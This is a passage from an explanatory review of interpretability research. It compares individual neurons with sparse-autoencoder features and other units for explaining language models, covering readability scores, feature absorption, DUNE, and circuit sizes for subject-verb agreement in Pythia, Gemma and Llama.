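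The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron with period 10 responds similarly to 6 and 16. Each group writes to the cosine and sine directions for its own period, and the combined output of its neurons points to the sum, much as in the small transformer. Two neurons handle period 2, and removing just these two shifts probability towards neighbouring answers of the opposite parity.

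Feucht and colleagues tested the whole set by zeroing activations in this MLP. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the cyclic questions limited to one full cycle.

| Task | Full model | Only the 28 neurons kept | The 28 neurons removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 14.3 |
| Months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 8.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 4.2 |
| Addition | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 0.5 |

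The 28 neurons account for most of this layer's contribution to answering these questions, but they are not a complete circuit for addition because the rest of the model was left intact. Feucht and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.4 by eye. Most of the new errors involved large numbers, so they think the threshold missed some neurons with long periods. The set also worked less well on one rewording of the hours question, where keeping only these neurons gave 20% accuracy and removing them gave 23%.

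In this study, DAS identified the subspace where the model stores the sum. The directions in that subspace did not explain how the MLP produces the sum, but the neurons did. Llama's MLPs are gated, so each neuron multiplies two readings of its input. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the number of hours to add, which gives the model a direct way to form the products that rotation requires.

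## Dictionaries against neurons in small language models

Researchers knew from the mathematics of modular addition which waves to look for. Nobody has a similar list of the features a model of ordinary text ought to represent, so researchers need another way to judge a set of units. In 2023 two teams trained sparse autoencoders on small language models and judged the results mainly by readability, meaning how well a person or another language model could describe when a unit fires.

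### A one-layer transformer with 512 neurons

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied what they considered roughly the simplest language model that nobody yet understood. The model has one attention block and one MLP block with 512 ReLU neurons, and was trained on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection. They trained SAEs on the neurons' activations just after the ReLU, so the SAE features are compared with actual neurons.

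Another advantage of a one-layer model is that the MLP's output goes almost directly to the logits, so each feature has a nearly fixed effect on the model's predictions. An active feature raises the logits of certain next tokens and lowers others, in proportion to its activation.

The SAE uses separate matrices for encoding and decoding, and subtracts a learned constant from the activations first:

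f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e),  x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

Here x is the vector of 512 neuron activations and f lists how active each feature is. Column i of W_d is the direction of feature i, and row i of W_e is its detector. With separate matrices, two features with similar directions can have less similar detectors, which makes the features easier to tell apart.

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors. They concentrated on one with 4,096 features, eight for each neuron. Of these, 168 did not fire on any of 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. They excluded both groups and compared the remaining 3,636 features with the neurons.

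### The Arabic-script feature and its nearest neuron

One of the features responds to text in Arabic script, including Farsi and Urdu. Arabic letters have their own ranges of character codes, so a program can check where the script appears without anyone interpreting the feature. Arabic script accounts for 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5.

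The feature also misses some Arabic text. In a random sample, it failed to fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". Another Arabic-script feature fired on exactly those five. Over 40 million tokens, the main feature's activation correlated at 0.74 with the program's measure of Arabic script.

To find the feature's effect on the output, Bricken and colleagues multiplied its direction by the weights that follow the neurons. The feature has close to zero effect on most tokens' logits but clearly raises those of a small, separate group, mainly Arabic characters and the fragments from which the model assembles them. Subtracting the feature from the activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, as expected. When the researchers fixed features at high values, the model generated text that matched their interpretations of those features. The SAE's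 training does not use the weights after the neurons, so these effects are independent evidence that the model uses the feature.

Someone studying the model neuron by neuron would probably not have discovered any of this. Bricken and colleagues looked for neurons with Arabic script among their 20 strongest examples and found only one, with one example in Arabic, 18 in English and one in Cyrillic. The neuron whose activations correlate best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part, and many of the tokens it promotes are Russian or Korean. Different languages rarely appear together, so they can share a neuron without much harm to the model's predictions.

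The feature's direction is spread over many neurons. Twenty-seven have weights of at least 0.1 in absolute value, and the three largest are all negative, so the feature partly consists of certain neurons being less active than usual.

Features for DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) gave similar results. The base64 feature's closest neuron has a correlation of only 0.18 with it and also responds to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. Bricken and colleagues say they picked these features because they were easy to test, so the examples don't show how typical such features are. In a comment published with the paper, Neel Nanda addressed this by repeating the experiment on another one-layer model. About 4% of his features were close to a single neuron, another 4% combined two to ten neurons, and the other 92% were spread over many. He also found from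 their kurtosis that the neuron axes were still privileged, so a basis can be privileged even when most features don't align with it.

### Ratings by a person and by a language model

To test typical features, one of the researchers rated a random sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which. For each unit he saw examples from evenly spaced intervals between zero and its maximum activation, together with the tokens it promotes. He formed a hypothesis and scored it out of 14:

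- up to 3 points for his confidence in the hypothesis,
- up to 5 for how well it fitted the activations in the interval,
- up to 3 for how well it fitted the promoted tokens, with a consolation point if the misfits had clearly smaller effects,
- up to 3 for how specific it was.

A rater scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons, meaning he couldn't form any hypothesis about the typical neuron.

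This is a far bigger gap than Colin and colleagues found in image classifiers, where people answered about three quarters of the neuron trials correctly. Colin and colleagues used only images that strongly activated a neuron, whereas Bricken and colleagues gave weak activations as much attention as strong ones. This matters because polysemantic neurons often seem to respond to a single thing when only their strongest activations are considered. One of the paper's authors did all the rating for Bricken and colleagues, and he may sometimes have been able to guess which units were neurons, because neurons fire on much more of the text.

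For a larger sample, the team used a method from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). A language model writes a description of a unit from examples of the unit's activations. A model given only that description then predicts the unit's activations on new text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

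In Bricken and colleagues' version, Anthropic's model Claude 2 saw 49 examples of each unit and made predictions for 60 others, each nine tokens long, for a total of 540 predictions per unit. Its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons.

Claude also used the same descriptions to judge which tokens a unit promotes. Half of the 100 tokens for each unit were random and half were among those it promotes most, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude averaged 74% for features and 58% for neurons. The test concerns a unit's fixed output weights, so a unit can't score well merely by being inactive on most text.

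A high score for predicted activations does not prove that a unit reflects what the model has learned, because features from a copy of the transformer with shuffled weights had an even higher median score.

The team also compared two transformers trained from different random starting weights. They matched each feature in one model with the most similar feature in the other, and did the same for neurons. The median correlation was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons. The comparison slightly favours the dictionary, because each feature had about 4,000 possible partners and each neuron only 512, but it suggests that the features are not specific to one training run.

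### Which coordinates count as neurons in Pythia

Cunningham and colleagues compared their SAE features with four alternatives: the default basis, random directions, PCA and ICA. In their main experiment, they took 150 units of each kind from every layer of Pythia-70M and scored them with Bills and colleagues' method. GPT-4 wrote a description of each unit, and GPT-3.5 used it to predict the unit's activations on ten 64-token fragments of text, five that strongly activated the unit and five chosen at random.

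The SAE features scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but the advantage shrank with depth. In layer 4 the features scored about the same as ICA, and in layer 5, the last, they were barely better than the baselines. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that either SAEs or the scoring method may work less well in late layers. Late features may be best explained by their effect on the output, and the language model used for scoring is not given that information.

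The scores were modest even in an early layer. The first five features in the layer 1 dictionary, whose order is arbitrary, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The highest-scoring description lists responses to the number 5 and weaker responses to personal names and some nouns, so it hardly describes a feature with a single meaning.

The "default basis" in this experiment consists of the 512 coordinates of the residual stream, not neurons. Cunningham and colleagues found these coordinates no more interpretable than random directions, which is consistent with the weak case for treating them as units. The dictionary's advantage over them shows that it is better than an arbitrary set of axes, but leaves open whether it is better than neurons.

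Bills and colleagues found that MLP neurons in a GPT-2 model scored higher than random directions in the same layer. They then improved random directions by alternately writing a description and adjusting the direction to fit it, and the adjusted directions scored far above the neurons. As in image classifiers, the neuron axes are better than random ones, but better directions exist. The result also shows that optimizing for the score can find high-scoring directions whether or not the network uses them.

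Cunningham and colleagues tested real neurons only in an additional experiment on Pythia-70M's MLPs. Many features were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others never fired. Outside the early layers, a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons might have fewer than half of them active enough to score, leaving fewer usable features than neurons. Bricken and colleagues had much less trouble with inactive features, partly because they repeatedly reset them during training to match activations that the SAE reconstructed badly.

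In the residual stream, dictionaries with fewer features than the stream has dimensions were about as interpretable as larger ones, though the larger ones reconstructed more of the activations. Finding interpretable features is therefore not enough to show superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether their features affect the output, using the larger Pythia-410M. They gave it sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They then ran the model with another name in place of Bob and copied the values of selected features from that run into the first. Shifting the predictions a given distance towards the new name took fewer changes with the dictionary than with PCA. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty had no such advantage.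 They did not test neurons, so the experiment shows only that the sparse dictionary isolates this behaviour better than PCA does.

### Whether sparsity alone raises the score

Dictionary features fire much less often than neurons, and this difference alone can change a correlation. On the random text in Bricken and colleagues' test, an average of 88% of a feature's activations were zero, compared with 54% of a neuron's.

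Suppose a description predicts an activation of 10 on one of ten tokens and zero on the rest. A sparse unit that behaves exactly as predicted gets a correlation of 1. A neuron that also reaches 10 on that token, but has an activation of 4 on five of the others and zero on the remaining four, gets only 0.78. The description predicts the strongest activation of both units equally well. Whether the neuron's lower score is justified depends on whether the model uses the weaker activations.

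Other ways of scoring put sparse units at a disadvantage. When Bricken and colleagues weighted their examples to match how often each activation level occurs in ordinary text, many features scored close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed much less. Most features fire so rarely that almost all the weight falls on text where they are inactive, and even a few false positives sharply lower the correlation.

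All the scores also fell considerably when Cunningham and colleagues scored units only on random fragments, though SAE features still outperformed the baselines, especially in the early layers. Ten fragments contain only 640 tokens, usually too few to include a strong activation of a rare feature, so scoring on random fragments alone probably underestimates the dictionary.

A more direct test is to make the alternatives equally sparse. Cunningham and colleagues did this for PCA and ICA by allowing only K directions to be active on each token, where K was the average number of active features in a dictionary. This narrowed the gap only slightly, but they did not apply the restriction to the default basis.

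Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) kept only the k most active neurons and set the others to zero in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. SAE features were still much more interpretable than these sparse neurons, which is good evidence that the dictionary's advantage is not just a side effect of sparsity. Removing most of a layer's activations also changes what the layer does, so sparse neurons lose some of the exactness that made neurons attractive as a baseline.

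### What the reconstruction loses

A readable dictionary may describe only part of what a layer does. Bricken and colleagues measured this by replacing the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction and recording how much worse the model predicted text. They divided the damage by the damage from setting all the neurons to zero:

share of loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L_zero − L),

where L is the original model's loss, L_SAE the loss with the reconstruction, and L_zero the loss without the MLP. The dictionary of 4,096 features recovered 79%. One with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. The neurons recover 100% by definition.

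Even 79% may sound better than it is, because the baseline is a model that has suddenly lost its only MLP, and such a model performs very badly. In informal experiments, Bricken and colleagues found that a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP recovered similarly high percentages. They also expect the remaining loss to involve a long tail of rare features, so each further improvement would require more features than the last.

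Cunningham and colleagues reported the damage as perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Replacing the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their reconstruction raised perplexity from 25 to 40, an increase in loss of about 0.47. The model has six layers, and an explanation built from dictionaries in every layer would have to account for the errors in all of them.

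### Splitting and absorption

Because of feature splitting, the features also depend on the dictionary's size. In Bricken and colleagues' dictionary of 512 features, one feature covers base64 text. Their dictionary of 4,096 features has three base64 features, and the one with 16,384 has many more.

The split into three made sense. One feature responds more to letters and another more to digits. The digit feature is much less likely to predict another digit next, because the tokeniser would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token. The third feature responds to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The larger dictionary had separated cases that the smaller one combined, and the researchers had not expected the model to distinguish them.

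One less reassuring case is a large dictionary with over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. The model may represent "the" in physics and "the" in mathematics as separate features, which would let it predict the following noun more precisely. Or it may represent the word and the topic separately, in which case the sparsity penalty has merged them because one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than two. Bricken and colleagues think the first explanation is at least partly right.

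They are also not very concerned about dictionary size, and suggest that a small dictionary can serve as a summary of a larger one. But size matters for comparisons with neurons, because a behaviour that depends on ten features in one dictionary might depend on three or thirty in another of a different size. Cunningham and colleagues found no clear best value for the sparsity penalty either, since reconstruction got steadily worse as features became sparser, with no bend in the curve.

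In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified a more harmful kind of splitting, which they call feature absorption. For example, a feature that seems to detect words beginning with S may not activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" already represents its first letter.

It happens because of the sparsity penalty. Let u and v be perpendicular unit vectors, where u is the direction for "begins with S" and v is the direction for everything else about "short". The model's activation on "short" is u + v.

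- **Separate features.** One feature fires along u and the other along v, each with strength 1. The sum of the activations is 2.
- **Absorption.** A single feature points along (u + v)/√2 and fires with strength √2. The sum is about 1.41, and the S feature stays at zero.

Both options reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the training loss favours absorption. The dictionary then contains a feature whose simple description is wrong for particular words, and removing that feature leaves some of the model's information about first letters in place. The Arabic-script feature may fail to activate on "al-" for a similar reason.

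An automated score can easily miss absorption. If a feature's description is "words beginning with S", a handful of exceptions barely lowers the correlation, especially when few of them appear in the sample. Neurons can't have this form of absorption because they weren't fitted to the data with a sparsity penalty, but they also have many exceptions.

### Splitting units without a reconstruction error

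A more recent approach tries to make a model's own units more readable without approximating anything. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, assume that if a unit responds to several concepts, different inputs from the previous layer drive it each time. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the examples that activate the unit most strongly.
2. For each example, multiply every incoming activation by its weight to find what drove the unit, and group examples with similar patterns.
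3. Create one subunit for each group and divide the original weights among them. A weight that matters clearly more to some groups goes to their subunits, and the subunits share any other weight equally.
4. Add up the subunits to recover the original unit.

For example, suppose a unit reads three inputs with weights (2, 1, 0.5). One group of examples depends on the first input, another depends on the second, and both depend equally on the third. The subunits get the weights (2, 0, 0.25) and (0, 1, 0.25). These add up to the original weights, so the subunits' weighted sums add up to the original unit's weighted sum on every example, including examples the method did not use.

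Bağcı and colleagues developed DUNE mainly for image models. To test whether the improvement came only from having more units, they divided the weights of one of these models into random groups. The random subunits were substantially less coherent than DUNE's.

They then applied DUNE to Gemma 3 270M, a small language model from Google. There they split the coordinates of the MLP outputs, which they call neurons, although the real MLP neurons are the inputs to these coordinates. On this model, DUNE therefore sorts the real neurons into overlapping groups by what they contribute to each output coordinate, rather than taking individual neurons apart.

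In layer 16, they compared the subunits with SAEs and transcoders that had about 25 features for each output coordinate. DUNE's reconstruction was exact, and the model's predictions did not measurably change. The results for readability varied with the test:

| Test | Result for DUNE |
|---|---|
| Predict how strongly a unit fires across a new passage | Highest score of all the methods (8.3) |
| Predict from a description whether a unit fires, counting activations above 1% of its maximum | Behind some SAEs and transcoders |
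| The same, counting only activations above 25% | Highest score (85.5) |
| Spot the odd passage among ones with activations above 75% | 38.3, against 42.6 for the SAE ahead of it |
| Separate active from comparison passages with a text encoder | 77.3, up from 69.5 for the original coordinates, but below the best dictionaries |

The threshold matters because DUNE's subunits are dense. They often have weak activations, sometimes negative ones, and these count as firing when the threshold is low. The same problem affects comparisons between neurons and SAE features, but DUNE has no top-k rule that removes weak activations, so its subunits still add up exactly.

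On another layer of Gemma and on Qwen3 0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, the reconstruction was again exact, but DUNE's ranking varied. Bağcı and colleagues built only one version of DUNE for each layer because of the cost, so the results don't show how much a second run would differ. They also didn't score the MLP neurons themselves, so we don't know whether DUNE's groups are easier to read than the individual neurons in them.

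Exactness also requires a long list of units. DUNE splits each coordinate separately, so the same concept can appear as a subunit of many coordinates. Bağcı and colleagues note that pruning these duplicates would shorten the list, but the remaining subunits would no longer add up to the original model.

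## Subject-verb agreement circuits built from neurons or from features

Readability scores apply to one unit at a time. To explain a particular behaviour, a researcher also needs to know how many units it involves, because an explanation with 50,000 parts is hard to use even if each part is readable. Two teams counted the units needed for subject-verb agreement. In 2025, one found that circuits of neurons were far larger than circuits of SAE features, but in 2026 the other found that neuron circuits could be about as small.

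### The task and how researchers score a circuit

An English verb has to agree with its subject, so a model that has read "The parents" should predict "are" rather than "is". The task has four versions:

| Version | Beginning of the sentence | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |
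| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |

In the last two versions, another noun comes between the subject and its verb, and the model has to ignore it. Each sentence has a counterpart in which the verb's subject changes number, such as "The parent" for "The parents".

The metric m is the difference between two logits, for example the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". If m is 3, the model assigns "are" about 20 times the probability of "is".

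A circuit C is a set of units, and a unit that matters at two positions in the sentence counts twice. To test the circuit, researchers run the model while holding every unit outside the circuit at its average activation. They compare the result m(C) with m(M), from the full model, and m(∅), from a run in which every unit is held at its average:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Completeness uses the same formula, but holds the circuit's units at their averages and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Suppose m is 3 for the full model and 0.5 with every unit at its average. If the circuit alone gives 2.5, its faithfulness is 0.8. If the model without the circuit gives 0.75, the completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. A high completeness score means that the model can still do much of the task without the circuit.

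### Integrated gradients

The most direct way to find the important units is to replace a unit's activation on the original sentence with its activation on the counterpart sentence and measure how much m changes. This takes a separate run for every unit. Gradients are much faster because they estimate the effects of many units at once.

The simplest estimate multiplies the change in a unit's activation by the gradient of m. It fails when the unit's effect levels off. Suppose m rises one-for-one with a unit's activation until the activation reaches 1, and then stays flat. If the activation is 0 in the counterpart and 2 in the original, the unit changes m by 1. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimate is also zero.

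Integrated gradients (IG) avoids this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two activations:

IG(v) = (v − v′) × average of ∂m/∂v,

where v is the activation on the original sentence and v′ the activation on its counterpart. In the example, the gradient is 1 for half of the way and 0 for the rest, so IG gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, the correct answer. Both teams averaged over ten points. The circuit then consists of the units with the largest scores.

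### Feature circuits in Pythia and Gemma

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to Pythia-70M and to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They trained their own SAEs for Pythia, with 64 features per dimension of the original vector, and used Google's published SAEs for Gemma, with eight features per dimension. The SAEs covered the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks as well as the residual stream.

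The feature circuits were much smaller than the neuron circuits. About 100 feature nodes explained most of Pythia's performance and about 500 explained most of Gemma's, while explaining half took around 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. Averaging out a few feature nodes also eliminated the models' ability to do the task, while doing so with neurons took hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. Crowdworkers rated Pythia's features as significantly more interpretable than its neurons.

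The small circuits also suggested how the models do the task. In sentences such as "The girl that the teacher sees", some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural. Others detect the boundaries of the relative clause and help move the information about the subject to the end of the clause, where a third group promotes the matching verb. The circuits that Marks and colleagues annotated had 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, but each had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so most of the behaviour depended on nodes they had not annotated.

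The SAE's reconstruction error is one problem with the comparison. Marks and colleagues allowed the whole error vector at one position to count as a single node. They acknowledged that such a node can't be fairly compared with a neuron, since it includes all the vector's dimensions, and repeated the tests without error nodes. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the models and lowered the maximum faithfulness of feature circuits. Removing only the errors in the attention and MLP blocks did less damage.

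The other problem is that, for the MLP part of the neuron baseline, Marks and colleagues used the coordinates of the block's output, which are not neurons in the strict sense.

### MLP activations instead of MLP outputs

Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison with the MLP activations, whose axes are privileged. They used Llama 3.1 8B and the same four versions of the task, finding each circuit with 300 pairs of sentences and testing it on 40 others. The features came from Llama Scope, a published set of SAEs with eight features per dimension, trained on the MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual stream.

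With IG, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than similarly scoring circuits of MLP outputs. Using activations instead of outputs as the "neurons" therefore removed most of the neurons' disadvantage relative to SAE features, which still did somewhat better.

A neuron usually writes to many coordinates of the MLP output. If one neuron detects plural subjects, a circuit of activations can include it as a single node, while a circuit of outputs may need hundreds of coordinates to capture its effect. The distribution of the IG scores fits this explanation. The scores of MLP activations were more spread out than those of MLP outputs, with more extreme values, so a few top-scoring neurons could account for more of the behaviour. The most important output coordinates were also heavily concentrated in the last two layers, whereas the most important neurons were spread more evenly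 through the model.

### RelP

Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by replacing IG with relevance patching (RelP), a method they developed at the same time as another team. Its score is

RelP(v) = (v − v′) × ∂m_R/∂v,

where m_R is the metric computed by a replacement model. The replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on the sentence in question, but treats some of its internal quantities as constants when calculating gradients. These are the attention weights, the scaling factor in layer normalisation and part of the MLP's nonlinearity.

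Llama's nonlinearity is SiLU(x) = x·σ(x), where σ(x) is a number between 0 and 1. At x = 2, σ(x) is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The ordinary gradient is 1.09, and multiplying it by the input gives an attribution of 2.18, which is more than the output. Treating σ(x) as a constant makes the gradient 0.88 and the attribution 1.76, which equals the output, as it should.

Llama's gated MLPs also multiply pairs of numbers. If the numbers are 2 and 3, the output is 6, but multiplying each number by its gradient gives 2 × 3 and 3 × 2, a total of 12. RelP therefore halves the gradients at each multiplication. Otherwise, a contribution would double every time it passed through an MLP.

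RelP needs one backward pass through the model, while IG needs ten. Arora and colleagues still tested the resulting circuits on the original model, so the approximation affects which neurons they choose but not the scores those neurons get.

With RelP, about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP helped SAE features on the MLP outputs only slightly and did not help those in the residual stream, so neurons were now about as sparse a basis as features.

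MLP activations still gave the smallest circuits when Arora and colleagues chose the neurons without matched pairs of sentences, using only the original sentences and zero in place of the counterpart's activation. The same was true when the researchers set the ablated units to zero instead of their average.

They also tested Gemma-2-2B, one of the two models that Marks and colleagues had used. Circuits of MLP activations were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, and were close in size to SAE circuits. Increasing the dictionary from about 16,000 to 65,000 features per layer made little difference. Results were similar for the larger Gemma-2-9B with the smaller dictionary. These results confirm that the choice of vector matters, but the evidence that neurons work as well as features comes mainly from Llama.

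### How fair the new comparison is

Arora and colleagues followed Marks and colleagues in allowing the SAE error to be a node in the circuit. In Llama, such a node has 4,096 dimensions but adds only one to the circuit's size. This gives the features an advantage, which makes the finding that neurons matched them more convincing.

Other choices may have favored neurons in the comparison. Llama Scope's SAEs were not trained for this task, and a better dictionary might give smaller circuits. The experiment also did not include transcoders, which are more direct alternatives to MLP neurons.

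The search method matters for features too. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* replaced IG with a learned mask that selects which SAE features to keep, and found smaller circuits on several tasks, including subject-verb agreement. Arora and colleagues applied the same new method to both neurons and features, but it helped neurons more. Using a learned mask for both would show whether neurons and features still tie under a stronger search.

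RelP is not clearly better on every problem, either. The circuit-finding part of MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, uses whole attention heads and MLP blocks as units. RelP's average error on Llama 3.1 there was 0.08, the same as that of the simple gradient estimate that IG was meant to improve on.

The experiment also covers only one kind of behaviour. Number agreement matters in a large share of English sentences, and in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, frequent features were the most likely to have their own neurons. Features may have a larger advantage on rarer behaviours, such as predicting Arabic text. Arora and colleagues traced neurons on several other tasks, but did not compare the sizes of neuron and SAE feature circuits on them.

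### Equal size and unequal readability

If two circuits each have 200 units, the one whose units people can understand is more useful. Arora and colleagues examined a 500-node circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". At the subject ("secretaries"), they found middle-layer neurons that track whether a noun is singular or plural. At the last noun ("cars"), they found late-layer neurons that track the form of the upcoming verb.

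Some of these neurons were easier to understand from examples than from their automatically written descriptions. One in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, but its description begins "words indicating qualities or categories". The highest-scoring neuron at the last noun has positive activations for the English pronoun "it" and negative activations for Russian nouns and pronouns. Arora and colleagues interpret it as a neuron for singular nouns and third-person pronouns whose sign depends on the language.

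A larger test used 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, the method traced 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version trained for conversation. Arora and colleagues hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups matched those that Lindsey and colleagues found in another model in 2025 using cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the outputs of several layers.

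To test how each group affected the model's answers, Arora and colleagues multiplied the group's activations by a constant. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. Five of the six groups changed the top answer, but the group for the general idea of a state did not. Changing a single neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of the 50 questions.

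This is good evidence that some individual neurons have understandable roles. But the 23 neurons are only 9% of the traced circuit, and choosing them for their descriptions guaranteed that they would look readable. Arora and colleagues had also excluded 12 neurons that appeared in the circuits for every dataset, which they judged uninformative about the particular task. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

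Connections make the subject-verb agreement circuit harder to take apart. Among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, it took about 100,000 of the most important connections to reach a faithfulness above 0.8.

A neuron can be interpretable even when its automatic description is unhelpful. In 10,000 addition problems, Arora and colleagues looked for neurons whose contribution to the answer depended on the answer's last digit, and found at least one for every digit. One neuron in layer 21 almost perfectly separated sums ending in 1 from all others, but its automatic description mentions the word "and" before lists. A researcher relying on descriptions would have missed this neuron's role in addition, though the role is easy to test once suspected.

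Arora and colleagues work at Transluce, which also produced these neuron descriptions and so had already invested in neurons as units. Their criticism of the missing neuron control in earlier work is still sound. That work, by Ameisen and colleagues (2025), developed the circuit-tracing method that Lindsey and colleagues used. In its only comparison with neurons, the study selected them by how active they were, not by the gradient-based method. A very active neuron may have little effect on the answer, so this control could underestimate how well neurons work.

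### Groups of neurons found without choosing a task

Agreement, capitals and addition are all tasks that researchers chose in advance. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly work together on ordinary text. Their method has four steps:

1. For each of ten million prompts, multiply every neuron's activation by its gradient to estimate how much it affects the most likely next token. Keep the top five neurons in each layer.
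2. Connect two neurons if they appear together much more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
3. Use a clustering algorithm to divide the connected neurons into groups of at most 128, at six levels of detail.
4. Test the groups on another ten million prompts.

A group of neurons counts as an explanation of a prompt only if it passes three tests within the same set of layers. Setting the group's neurons to zero must change the prediction, removing all MLP neurons in those layers must also change it, and keeping only the group must leave it almost unchanged. When removing other neurons, Shilov and colleagues always keep a few that are important on more than 20% of prompts.

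They measure the change with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Each of the two removals must cause a divergence of at least 0.7, and keeping only the group must cause a divergence of at most 0.2.

One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, handles the word "an" by promoting words that start with a vowel. Shilov and colleagues tested the group on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. Keeping only the six and four always-important neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, gave a median of just 0.053. Three of the four always-important neurons match, by layer and number, neurons that Arora and colleagues excluded from their circuits. The excluded neurons may therefore be necessary to the computation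 even though they carry no information specific to the task.

The six neurons in the "an" group can largely replace one another. The table shows the average divergence on 100 prompts when the model keeps only some of them.

| Neurons kept from the group | Divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The layer 14 and layer 5 neurons | 0.07 |
| All except those two | 0.65 |
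| Only the layer 14 neuron | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

A researcher who removed these neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. The right unit for this behaviour is the group, as it was for the waves in the modular addition network. Other groups are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

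Another group, made up of nine neurons, determines whether the model predicts "is" or "are" after "there". After "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there", the full model gives "are" a probability close to 1, but without these neurons it gives "is" a higher probability than "are".

### How much of the model the groups explain

The groups explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of the test prompts. The share fell to 8.7% when a group had to explain at least four layers at once, and to 3.3% for twelve. Groups of no more than 16 neurons covered 6.7% of prompts. These figures don't show that a group accounts for the whole prediction, since the layers outside the test keep working normally.

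Shilov and colleagues report that a random baseline covers 3% of prompts, but this figure comes from a separate, smaller experiment in which they built the groups from one million prompts and tested them on about 850,000. They made the baseline by swapping neurons between groups within each layer, keeping the size of each group and how often each neuron appeared. The real groups covered 9.94% of prompts and the shuffled ones 2.91%.

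The real groups therefore did more than three times as well as the shuffled ones. The baseline is stricter than choosing neurons at random from the whole model, because it uses only neurons from groups that had explained at least one prompt. The baseline also shows that a group can pass the tests even if most of its neurons don't belong together. One influential neuron may sometimes be enough, as in the copying group.

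The same experiment supports Arora and colleagues' criticism of the earlier control. When Shilov and colleagues selected neurons by activation alone, coverage dropped from 9.94% to 2.72%, slightly below that of the shuffled groups. A baseline made of the most active neurons therefore probably makes the neuron basis look much worse than it is.

About 90% of prompts remain unexplained. Some of the missing behaviours may involve too many neurons for this method, but the search may have missed others. The search covers only the last token of each prompt, and at each level of detail a neuron can belong to only one group. In the toy networks, neurons often served several features, so the one-group limit could separate neurons that work together.

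Many of the groups also do fairly simple things. A language model sorted the groups at one level of detail by function and put 42% of them under common phrases such as "each other". Only 4% involved retrieving information or computing an answer. Shilov and colleagues suggest that a network may reserve small groups of neurons for frequent tasks that need precise answers, but they did not test this. They also did not run the same tests on SAE features, so their results show that neurons are good units for some behaviours, but not that neurons are better than features.

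### The claim that most neurons have one main meaning

Shilov and colleagues work at Goodfire, an American AI startup. Nick Cammarata, a researcher there, made a much broader claim in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argued that much of the evidence for polysemanticity comes from misreading neurons whose responses are related.

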